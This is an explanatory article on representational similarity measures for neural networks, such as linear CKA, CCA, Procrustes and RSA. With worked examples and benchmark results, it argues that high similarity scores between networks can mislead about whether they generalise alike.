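# Feature-map similarity between models trained with different objectives as a measure of generalisation, and why it can mislead

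## Feature maps, similarity scores and kinds of generalisation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Representational similarity measures compare these inner numbers in two networks and return a single score. Researchers apply them to networks that differ in size, training data, random starting values or training objective. The training objective is the loss function that training minimises, together with the labels or targets it uses.

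People often argue from a high similarity score that two networks have learned the same thing, and so will behave alike on data that neither has seen. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) came close to making this argument in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They trained groups of five image classifiers, each group wider than the last, and measured how far apart the activations of the networks in a group were on the training images. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between that distance and accuracy on new images was −0.96, and they suggested that the distance might be "a strong predictor of test accuracy". However, width varied along with both quantities and could have driven both. The idea persists in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which describes representations as a source of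 insight into how models generalise and as a tractable way to compare their inductive biases (the kinds of solution that training tends to favour).

Whether the argument works depends on what the score measures and on what "alike" means. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 50 measures, distinguishes representational measures, which compare the activations of inner layers, from functional measures, which compare outputs. The argument above uses a representational score to draw a conclusion about function.

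### From a layer to a matrix

Take one layer of an image classifier, with $D$ neurons. In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron adds up the numbers from the layer before, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a fixed non-linear rule to the sum. The result is its activation. Feed in $N$ images, write the activations in a table with one row per image and one column per neuron, and you have the layer's feature map, or representation: an $N \times D$ matrix $X$. (Vision researchers sometimes use "feature map" for a single channel of a layer. Here it always means the whole matrix.)

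The second network gets the same $N$ images (the comparison inputs) and yields a matrix $Y$ of size $N \times D'$. Row 12 of $X$ and row 12 of $Y$ belong to the same image, but the columns have no such correspondence. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of the feature map without changing the function the network computes. Since training starts from random weights, neuron 12 in one network has no particular correspondence to neuron 12 in another. Reordering the columns is not enough to match them, because a feature that one network concentrates in a single neuron may be spread over several in the other. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

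Convolutional networks were the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters, called channels, at every position of a grid laid over the image, so its activations form a block rather than a list and can be arranged in a matrix in more than one way. Suppose the grid is 8 by 8, there are 64 channels and the comparison inputs are 1,000 images. Treating every position of every channel as its own neuron gives a matrix of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Treating every position as its own input gives 64,000 rows and 64 columns. This choice can determine whether a similarity score is meaningful, as the argument about invertible linear maps below will show.

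### The scores

The formulas in this part assume that $X$ and $Y$ are centred, meaning each column has had its mean subtracted. Adding a constant to a neuron's activations therefore does not change the result.

**Linear CKA.** Centred kernel alignment with a linear kernel is probably the best known of these scores. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks:

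$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is a sum over all pairs of neurons, one from each network. Each pair contributes the square of the dot product of the two neurons' activations across the images. The numerator can also be computed from similarities between images. Each entry of the $N \times N$ matrix $XX^{\top}$ is the dot product of two images' rows, which is large when the layer represents the two images alike. $YY^{\top}$ is the corresponding matrix for the other network. The numerator equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in these two matrices, and the denominator rescales it so that linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between them. Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high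 when the two layers represent the same pairs of images as alike, so it does not require matching individual neurons across networks.

Linear CKA weights directions by how much the activations vary along them. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it as a sum over pairs of principal directions, one from each network, in which each pair counts in proportion to the product of the two variances. A direction with little variance therefore hardly affects the score, even though the readout (the layers after the compared one) may amplify it with large weights and rely on it heavily. A single image with extreme activations can also dominate the sums in the formula.

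**Mean CCA and PWCCA.** Canonical correlation analysis looks for linear combinations of neurons. It picks weights $w$ for the columns of $X$ and $v$ for the columns of $Y$ so that $Xw$ and $Yv$ correlate as strongly as possible over the comparison inputs. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pair already found, and so on until the narrower layer has no directions left. With $D \le D'$, the mean CCA score is the average:

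$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\rho_i$$

A value of 1 means that every neuron in the narrower layer is an exact linear combination of neurons in the other. The average gives every direction the same say, however little the activations vary along it. Morcos and colleagues thought this a mistake. They watched the $\rho_i$ during training and saw many of them still changing long after the network's performance had settled, which suggested that those directions were noise. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, is

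$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert$$

where $h_i$ is the combination $Xw_i$ scaled to length one and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A correlation counts for more if its direction accounts for more of the original activations. Since the weights come from $X$ alone, swapping the two networks can change the score.

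**Orthogonal Procrustes distance.** This one lays one feature map over the other. Think of each map as a cloud of $N$ points, one per image. Rotate or reflect the first cloud until it fits the second as closely as possible, then measure what distance remains:

$$d(X,Y)^2=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (its strengths along a set of perpendicular directions). If one layer is narrower, its map is padded with columns of zeros. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first centre both maps and divide each by its Frobenius norm. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2, where 0 means a perfect fit. Procrustes is closely related to linear CKA, since both depend on the singular values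 of $X^{\top}Y$. But CKA adds up the squares of these values, while Procrustes adds up the values themselves, so the few strongest shared directions have more influence on CKA.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience, where a row may hold a brain region's response to a picture. The researcher makes a table of the distances between every pair of rows for each system, then correlates the two tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes such a table as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The researcher chooses the distance measure and the type of correlation, and different choices can give different results.

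**Stitching** connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small layer trained to translate between them while everything else stays frozen. The score compares the joined network's accuracy with the receiver's own. Klabunde and colleagues class stitching as a functional measure because it compares outputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that stitching network A into network B often gives a different result from stitching B into A, and concludes that a sound comparison needs both.

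Each of these measures is invariant to certain changes to a feature map. The table covers cases where only the map changes and the measure is then recomputed.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Scaling the whole map | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | can change the score |
| Mean CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| PWCCA | can change the score if applied to $X$ | no effect | can change the score if applied to $X$ |
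| Orthogonal Procrustes, after centring and rescaling | no effect | no effect | can change the score |
| RSA with Euclidean distance and rank correlation | no effect | no effect | can change the score |
| Stitching with a linear layer | no effect, apart from training noise | no effect, apart from training noise | no effect, apart from training noise |

An invertible linear map mixes the neurons in a way that a second linear map can reverse. Such maps include rotations, but also stretching the cloud of points a thousandfold in one direction and squashing it in another. Without the rescaling step, the Procrustes distance depends on scale. RSA is no longer invariant to rotation if the user compares rows by Pearson correlation, because that correlation subtracts each row's average over the neurons, and a rotation changes the average.

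### Should an invertible linear map count as a difference?

There is a good case that a similarity score should not change when a layer's activations are mixed by an invertible linear transformation. Raghu and colleagues made this case in 2017, when they introduced CCA-based comparison of trained networks. The next layer can absorb the reverse mixing into its weights, which leaves the network's output exactly the same.

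Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that similarity measures unchanged by invertible linear maps of their first argument cannot distinguish between certain feature maps. If the layer has at least as many neurons as there are comparison inputs ($D \ge N$), such a measure gives all feature maps of that size with linearly independent rows the same score against any given third map $Z$. To prove this for two such maps, $X$ and $Y$, we add $D-N$ suitable rows to each, which gives square invertible matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible, and $X'A = Y'$. The top $N$ rows of that equation give $XA = Y$, so $X$ and $Y$ differ only by an invertible linear map and must get the same score.

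With enough neurons, stretching and shearing can move any set of points onto any other set. A trained layer, an untrained layer and a table of random numbers would therefore all get the same similarity score. Some convolutional layers meet this condition because they have more neurons than their training set has images. The theorem applies to the 1,000 by 4,096 matrix from the example above, but not to the 64,000 by 64 version of the same activations.

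This argument rules out mean CCA only where neurons match or outnumber inputs, and a researcher can often add inputs. Kornblith and colleagues therefore gave a second argument that does not depend on the number of neurons or inputs. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to linear maps, because it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks started from different random weights also end up with similar large-variance directions, and a score that discards scale misses this similarity.

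They supported this with a test on ten convolutional networks that shared a ten-layer design and differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, the researchers found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it sat at the same depth. They compared the layers using the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1% and mean CCA 1.4%. This large gap did not appear on transformers, the design behind today's language models. Depending on where in the layer the activations came from, mean CCA matched between 85% and 95% of transformer layers, and linear CKA between 74% and 96%.

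### Reading a layer-by-layer heatmap

Researchers usually compute the score for every layer of network A against every layer of network B and show the results as a grid, with A's layers along one side, B's along the other, and each cell coloured by its score. When a network is compared with itself, every cell on the diagonal is 1 because it compares a layer with itself.

When the two networks are different, a bright diagonal means that layers at the same depth resemble each other more than they resemble other layers. A bright square block means that a run of successive layers has nearly the same feature map. Kornblith and colleagues found such a block when they made a convolutional network eight times deeper, and more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. The accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen layer, stopped rising less than halfway through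 the network, which confirmed that those layers were adding little. The deeper network also did worse on CIFAR-10 than the original, at 91.3% against 93.9%. Residual networks, in which shortcuts carry activations past some layers, show a fine checkered grid because the layers just after a shortcut rejoins the main path resemble one another more than they resemble the layers in between.

Different similarity scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models, twelve-layer language models from 2018, trained from different random starting weights. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network. By linear CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 in its own network. Someone who saw only the PWCCA scores would conclude that the random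 start matters more than depth, while the CKA scores alone would suggest the reverse.

The colours in a heatmap also make it easy to misread scores as percentages. Linear CKA is a cosine, and a cosine of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. A score of 0 is also not the natural baseline. Klabunde and colleagues' survey describes an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which two networks with random weights scored higher on CKA and RSA than two networks trained for the same task. This happens because images that resemble each other pixel by pixel get similar activations in early layers, whatever the weights. A bright corner where two sets of early layers meet may therefore reflect the comparison inputs more than anything the networks learned. A heatmap is easier to trust when shown beside one for untrained networks on the same inputs.

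### Five things "generalise alike" can mean

Equal test accuracy is the loosest of these senses. It means that both networks get the same share of new examples right when those examples come from the same source as the training data (in-distribution accuracy). Morcos and colleagues spoke of prediction in this sense.

Agreement on individual predictions is a stricter criterion than equal accuracy. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate might make exactly the same mistakes, or they might never err on the same image and so disagree on 20% of images. In general, with error rates $e$ and $e'$, the disagreement rate can be anywhere from $|e-e'|$ to $e+e'$ (or 1, if that is smaller). Accurate networks must agree on most inputs, so a raw agreement rate overstates their similarity, and Klabunde and colleagues recommend measures that correct for error rate and for chance. Finer measures compare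 both the networks' top choices and the probabilities they assign to each class.

Two models have equal out-of-distribution accuracy when they are equally accurate on data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs from another camera or sentences built so that a common rule of thumb fails. Agreement on ordinary test data does not establish this, because two networks can give the same answer to every ordinary test image for different reasons, and those reasons lead to different answers only when the data change.

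Equal transfer means that two networks are equally useful for another task. To test this, a researcher may freeze the features and train a linear probe on them, or train the whole network further. The two procedures can rank networks differently, so a claim about transfer needs to specify which one was used. A representational score bears most directly on frozen transfer, because the probe's only input is the feature map. Boix-Adsera and colleagues proposed GULP, a measure of how far the predictions of linear regressions fitted on two feature maps can diverge. Without regularisation, GULP reduces to a linear function of a similarity score, the mean squared CCA correlation.

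Finally, two networks may rely on the same input features, as when both recognise a cow by its shape, or on different ones, as when one uses the shape and the other uses the grass. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, like the grass, is called a shortcut. Relying on the same features is the sense closest to having "learned the same thing". Accuracy on ordinary test data gives almost no information about whether two networks do this, because cows and grass appear together in that data.

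Klabunde and colleagues' argument limits what a similarity score can reveal about any of the five. If two networks give different outputs, their feature maps must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step explains the difference. But networks with different feature maps can also produce the same outputs. A high score does not guarantee the same outputs either, because the measure may ignore a change that affects the readout. They conclude that one should not generally expect representational and functional measures to correlate.

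*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* calls representational similarity sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. This conflicts with the point above less than it seems to, because the paper defines functional similarity by what a newly trained predictor, such as a stitching layer, can extract from the features. If one feature map can be rebuilt from the other, a new predictor can do equally well on either. But the two networks' own readouts may use different parts of the available information. A linear CKA of 0.9 on a few thousand images also falls far short of showing that one map can be rebuilt exactly from the other on all inputs.

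The most systematic evidence comes from *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that ran 24 representational similarity measures through six tests on image, language and graph models. Three of the tests correspond to senses of "alike" given above. Two of these use models that differ only in their random seed. One checks whether lower similarity goes with a larger gap in accuracy, and the other checks whether it goes with a larger difference in outputs. The third test adds a shortcut to the training data that reveals the label, varies how reliable the shortcut is, and checks whether models trained with equally reliable shortcuts score as more similar to each other than to the rest.

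On an 18-layer residual network for image classification, linear CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly, with the maximum score of 1.00, but its rank correlation was only 0.36 with the accuracy gap and 0.30 with the output difference. On BERT models classifying film reviews, the shortcut score fell to 0.38 and the correlation with the accuracy gap fell to −0.06, while the correlation with the output difference rose to 0.48. Linear CKA can therefore track reliance on a shortcut in one kind of network and largely miss it in another. No other measure did well across all tests and domains either. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which introduces a newer family of measures and tests it on the same benchmark, still calls the performance of similarity measures "very task-dependent".

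## A worked example with four images

Two networks can have a perfect similarity score and still behave differently on new data. A task with four images is enough to prove it: a red circle, a red square, a green circle and a green square. Two lists of numbers describe the images in that order:

$$u=(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad v=(1,-1,1,-1)$$

The list $u$ gives the colour, with 1 for red and −1 for green, and $v$ gives the shape, with 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The task is to name the shape, so $v$ is also the list of correct answers. The training set contains only the red circle and the green square. Colour and shape agree on those two images, so a network that uses colour fits the training data exactly as well as one that uses shape.

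Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, use a general version of this design. They arrange every combination of, say, three colours and three shapes in a grid, train a network only on the diagonal, and use its answers off the diagonal to find out which feature it relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) has a similar toy case with stars and moons, where position in the image predicts the label just as well as shape. The paper points out that a network cannot infer from such training data which rule was intended.

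### The comparison inputs

Suppose the compared layer has a single neuron in each network. In one network it encodes colour, so $X=u$, and in the other it encodes shape, so $Y=v$. On the two training images both feature maps are the column $(1,-1)$, which already has mean zero. Then $Y^{\top}X=1\cdot1+(-1)(-1)=2$, and $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ are also 2, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2^2}{2\cdot 2}=1.$$

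On all four images, $Y^{\top}X=1-1-1+1=0$, while $X^{\top}X=Y^{\top}Y=4$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0^2}{4\cdot 4}=0.$$

Adding two images lowers the similarity score from its maximum to its minimum. If each network's readout uses the only feature available to it, the colour network labels the red square a circle and the green circle a square, while the shape network labels both correctly.

The score of 1 is weak evidence that the layers are similar, because with two comparison inputs, linear CKA is 1 for any two layers that each respond differently to the two images. Centring makes one row the negative of the other, so every such layer has the same $2\times2$ matrix of dot products up to a scale factor. Larger samples can have a milder form of this problem. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between unrelated random feature maps with 200 inputs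 and 8,192 neurons, because each input's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the other inputs. A debiased version of CKA gives 0.001.

Debiasing does not fix the problem in this example. If 500 different red circles and 500 different green squares replace the two training images, the colour neuron and the shape neuron still produce identical columns, so any sensible similarity score will be at its maximum. Adding more images of these two kinds would not help, because the comparison needs images that pair colour and shape differently, such as red squares.

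Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the choice of inputs matters for speech. They used RSA to score how well various representations reproduce the known acoustic layout of vowels, and asked how far pretrained speech and audio models beat plain spectral features. The advantage was 0.0545, but estimates of it from two random choices of five English vowel categories differed by 0.146 on average. Going from five categories to 28 changed the advantage by only 0.005, so which vowels they compared mattered far more than how many. Rankings were more stable than raw values when the sets were large. Across 16 trained and spectral representations, the rankings from two random sets correlated at 0.92 with twenty categories but at only 0.31 with five.

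### The readout

Now give both networks both features. Each layer has two neurons, one for colour and one for shape, so $X$ and $Y$ are the same matrix with columns $u$ and $v$. Putting $Y=X$ in the formula gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,X)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F}=1$$

on any set of inputs where the features vary at all. Mean CCA is also 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. No choice of images or of representational measure can tell these two layers apart.

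The networks differ only in their readouts. One puts weights $(1,0)$ on the two neurons and outputs $u$; the other uses $(0,1)$ and outputs $v$. In both, a positive output means "circle".

| Image | In training? | Correct answer | Colour readout | Shape readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | circle | circle | circle |
| Red square | no | square | circle | square |
| Green circle | no | circle | square | circle |
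| Green square | yes | square | square | square |

The networks agree on everything in training. On the two new images the colour readout gets none right and the shape readout gets both.

Stitching does not detect this either. The stitching layer only has to copy one network's features into the other's readout for the joined network to perform exactly as well as the receiving network. This holds in both directions, so the two networks count as functionally the same under the definition in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, which does not consider their existing readouts.

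Comparing the outputs instead of the hidden layer would expose the difference on all four images, but not on the training pair alone. The outputs are $u$ and $v$, so their linear CKA is 0 on all four images and 1 on the training pair, as before.

Trained networks can fail in the same way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background, water or land, matched the bird 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 73.8%. It was only 38.4% for a network trained on images where the background always matched. Both networks still reached about 94% on birds against plain grey, so they had learned to recognise the birds, but a mismatched background could change their predictions.

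Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The digit perfectly predicted the label in training, while the picture did so in general. A network trained on these images got 0% accuracy on its worst group of mismatched images. They then froze the features and fitted a new linear classifier on images where the two halves matched no more often than chance. Worst-group accuracy became high when the bottom half showed digits or clothes. The old and new classifiers use the same feature map, so any representational similarity score comparing the two models at that layer would be perfect.

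Retraining the last layer does not always work so well. When the lower half of each image was a photograph of a car or truck and the shortcut was perfectly reliable, the new classifier recovered the harder feature much less well. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts. In such cases, the features themselves may be part of the problem.

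### The weighting

The networks can also have different features, with the difference too small for the score to register. Take a third list, $w=(1,-1,-1,1)$, which is 1 for the two training images and −1 for the other two. Both networks encode colour strongly. One of them also encodes shape weakly, while the other encodes $w$ weakly:

$$X=(10u,\;v),\qquad Y=(10u,\;w)$$

The lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ all have mean zero. Each has a dot product of 4 with itself and 0 with the other two. Therefore

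$$Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}400&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\top}X=Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}400&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{400^2}{400^2+4^2}=\frac{160000}{160016}=\frac{10000}{10001}\approx0.9999.$$

CCA first pairs colour with colour, the most correlated combination, which gives $\rho_1=1$. The remaining pair, $v$ and $w$, is uncorrelated, so $\rho_2=0$ and the mean CCA is 0.5.

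For the Procrustes distance, each map has a squared Frobenius norm of $400+4=404$. After scaling both maps to unit norm, the only non-zero singular value of $X^{\top}Y$ is $400/404$, so

$$d^2=1+1-2\cdot\frac{400}{404}=\frac{8}{404}\approx0.02$$

on a scale from 0 to 2. It is no accident that Procrustes sides with CKA here: *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that high linear CKA implies high similarity on a scaled Procrustes measure.

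The remaining measures give both high and low scores. PWCCA weights the two correlations by 20 and 2, which gives $20/22\approx0.91$. RSA with Euclidean distances gives more than 0.999 if it correlates the distances themselves, and 0.5 if it correlates their ranks. Ranking gives the gap between distances of 20 and 20.1 the same weight as the gap between 2 and 20.

Now ask for the shape. From $X$ it is easy: ignore the first neuron, read the second, and all four answers are right. From $Y$, a linear readout has the form $10a\,u+b\,w+c$, and it needs a positive output for circles and a negative one for squares:

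- red circle: $10a+b+c>0$
- green circle: $-10a-b+c>0$
- red square: $10a-b+c<0$
- green square: $-10a+b+c<0$

Adding the two inequalities for circles gives $c>0$, and adding the two for squares gives $c<0$. These cannot both hold, so at least one answer is wrong. Setting $a=-1$, $b=10$ and $c=1$ gives three right answers and misclassifies only the green square.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain how a score can be so high while one task is lost. They prove that linear CKA is a normalised average, over many possible labellings of the inputs, of how well the best linear readouts from the two layers agree (with a penalty on large weights). For a labelling $z$, the agreement is proportional to $z^{\top}XX^{\top}YY^{\top}z$. In the example, this is 640,000 when the labels are colours and 0 when they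 are shapes, so the entire score comes from colour. A small Procrustes distance likewise guarantees only that readouts are close on average. The paper also gives a worst-case version, the agreement on the least favourable labelling, which is 0 here.

The score is defensible, however, if both readouts start with zero weights and learn by gradient descent from the two training images alone. In the network with $X$, those images have features $(10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$, so every update is a multiple of $(10,1)$ and the output ends up proportional to $100u+v$. Colour therefore decides all four answers. In the network with $Y$, the updates to the second weight cancel, so colour decides again. The two networks give the same four answers, as a CKA of 0.9999 would suggest. They differ only in transfer, when somebody trains a new readout on all four images. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' argument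 that a score should be sensitive to the relative scale of features because gradient descent is.

The score stays high with factors much smaller than 10. With a factor of $k$ it is $k^4/(k^4+1)$, which is already 0.94 at $k=2$. Trained networks show similar imbalances. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network trained to report an easy (linear) feature and a hard (highly nonlinear) feature of its input. It reported both perfectly on held-out data, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. In the four-image example, a ten-to-one variance ratio means $k^2=10$, which gives a CKA of 0.99. By RSA, the network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks trained on the easy task alone and very different from those trained on the hard task alone. This is partly because networks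 learn easy features first. Their earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), reports that training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

Ding and colleagues found something similar in BERT. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least, until each measure showed a bigger change than it did between two models with different random seeds. Linear CKA reached that point only after 97% of the directions were deleted, when a linear probe's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% deleted and the probe at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and the probe at 75%.

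### From possible to likely

This example shows that two networks can have a high similarity score and still generalise differently. We can't tell from it how often this happens in trained networks, because the weights were chosen by hand and training reaches only some of the possible networks.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses two-layer linear networks. Among all the weights that fit the training data best, the same representations can support different functions, and the same function can arise from different representations. This freedom shrinks when only the solutions with the smallest weights are considered, which common training methods tend to favour. A smallest-weight network that takes the colour and shape of each image as its two inputs must output $(u+v)/2$. This output is correct on the training pair and exactly 0, or undecided, on the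 other two images. No two smallest-weight networks could disagree, because they all compute this same function.

Braun and colleagues also consider the solutions that best withstand random noise in their weights. In these solutions, the training data determine how similar the network's representations of any two training inputs are, but not how the network responds to any direction in which the training inputs never varied. In the four-image task, that is the direction in which colour and shape disagree, so the choice of comparison inputs can still make the similarity measure misleading.

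Practical networks are nonlinear, and they learn some features more readily than others. When Scimeca and colleagues made colour, shape, size and orientation equally good predictors of the label, all three kinds of network they trained relied overwhelmingly on colour, with little variation over ten random starts. Two networks trained in the same way on the red circle and the green square would therefore probably learn the same shortcut and make the same mistakes. Researchers have deliberately produced one network that relies on colour and another that relies on shape, but this generally requires different training data or labels.

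A high similarity score between two pretrained models can be a poor guide even to whether their probes are equally accurate. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared eight vision models by training probes to read physical measurements from their frozen features. Across the 28 pairs, linear CKA had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the difference in probe accuracy, though this is a small sample because each model appears in seven pairs. CLIP and SigLIP 2 had a CKA of 0.412, yet the share of variance their probes explained differed by 0.008. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a higher CKA, 0.881, but a larger difference, 0.033. One likely reason is that the probes had to predict only five numbers from about a thousand features, and many quite different feature maps allow this equally well.

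## Networks trained on true labels and on random labels

Much of the early evidence that similar feature maps are a sign of good generalisation came from networks trained on random labels. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that an image classifier can fit its training images almost perfectly even after their labels are randomly shuffled. Such a network can only memorise which label goes with which image, so it does no better than guessing on new images. It is useful to compare it with a network of the same design trained on the same images with their true labels, because we know in advance which of the two generalises.

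### Similarity at each depth

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with random labels. Each image had the same random label for all five networks in the second group. All ten networks had the same design and reached almost zero training loss. For each pair of networks and each layer, the researchers computed the PWCCA distance, which is 1 minus the PWCCA score. They used training images as inputs for the comparison and averaged each channel's activations over all positions in the image.

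In the early layers, the distance between two networks was about the same whether both were trained on true labels, both on random labels, or one on each. In the later layers, the distances between true-label networks were much smaller than those between random-label networks, but still well above zero. The random-label networks were as far from each other as from the true-label networks, even though they had exactly the same training objective, including the same label for every image.

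The results for the softmax layer, which outputs the probability of each class, depended on which images were used for the comparison. On training images, networks within both the true-label and random-label groups gave nearly identical outputs, because every network in a group had learned the same labels for those images. On test images, only the true-label networks still gave similar outputs. Someone who compared the random-label networks on training images alone would wrongly conclude that they compute the same function.

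Unweighted CCA gave the same broad pattern, but it did not show that the true-label networks became more similar in the last two layers. Cosine and Euclidean distances between the raw activations did not separate the groups, presumably because neurons in different networks do not correspond to one another.

Klabunde and colleagues included a related test in their 2024 *ReSi* benchmark. For each network design, they trained groups of five networks, each group with a different share of random labels, then checked whether pairs from the same group scored as more similar than pairs from different groups. The shares were 0%, 50% and 75% for image classifiers, 0%, 75% and 100% for BERT, and 0%, 25% and 100% for networks that classify graph nodes. They compared only the last hidden layer, using data held out from training.

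The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. A value of 1.00 means that every same-group pair scored higher than every mixed pair. Random scores would give about 0.29, because 30 of the 105 possible pairs among the fifteen networks are same-group pairs.

| Networks and data | Linear CKA | PWCCA | Orthogonal Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 (photographs) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
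| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GraphSAGE, small citation network | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GraphSAGE, large citation network | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Linear CKA went from a perfect result to a poor one when only the dataset changed, for both the image classifier and the graph network. PWCCA, the measure behind the 2018 result, did no better than chance on BERT. These figures do not directly contradict Morcos and colleagues, because the *ReSi* test also requires networks trained with many random labels to resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, a pattern the 2018 experiment did not find. This pattern did appear with linear CKA on ImageNet-100, but even the most heavily randomised networks had about a quarter of their labels right, so they still had some real structure to learn in common.

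A much cruder measure did better on BERT, scoring 0.96. It reduces each feature map to one number, the average cosine between an input's row and the mean row, and compares the numbers for the two maps. Heavy memorisation therefore changed BERT's feature maps in a way that is visible in each map separately. The same measure scored only 0.57 for GraphSAGE on a network of linked photographs.

### Could similarity replace a validation set?

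Morcos and colleagues found the correlation of −0.96 between distance and test accuracy in an experiment where they varied the width of their networks and kept all the labels true. The thirteen widths ranged from a quarter of the default number of channels to seven times the default. As width grew, the average distance between networks in a group fell from about 0.47 to 0.28, and test accuracy rose. Since measuring the distance requires only training images, they suggested that it might be used to predict test performance without a validation set, the labelled examples researchers normally hold back for this purpose.

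In a control with untrained networks, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 over the same range of widths, so most of the effect comes from training. But this does not show that the distance predicts accuracy any better than width does. Ranking the groups by their number of channels would have given much the same order, without comparing any activations. The correlation also rests on less evidence than the 130 pairs suggest, because they come from only thirteen groups of five networks, all the pairs in a group share a width, and each network appears in four pairs.

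The distance could replace a validation set only if it predicted accuracy among networks of the same width. The random-label experiment offers some evidence that it can, since all its networks had the same design and those that generalised were also more similar to each other. But the experiment compares only two extremes, so it does not show whether the distance can separate a good network from a slightly better one.

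In the same paper, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one design with various learning rates (the size of each training step) and compared their eighth layers. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, although many of the networks had similar test accuracy. The clusters matched almost perfectly the groups that an earlier study had found by deleting channels from each network and plotting its robustness to the deletions against its generalisation error. PWCCA had therefore detected a difference in how the networks work that would mostly not show up in test accuracy alone. This makes it useful for comparing networks, but not as a substitute for test accuracy. In the *ReSi* benchmark, which compared ten ResNet-18 networks differing only in their random seed, PWCCA had a rank correlation of −0.02 with the gap in accuracy.

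Group results are also a problem to apply to pairs, because the average distance within a group measures how much the result of a training procedure depends on the random start. A small distance means that the procedure is reproducible, not that its results are right. If every network trained on a dataset learns the same shortcut, as Scimeca and colleagues' networks did with colour, the group may look very uniform and still fail on data where the shortcut doesn't work.

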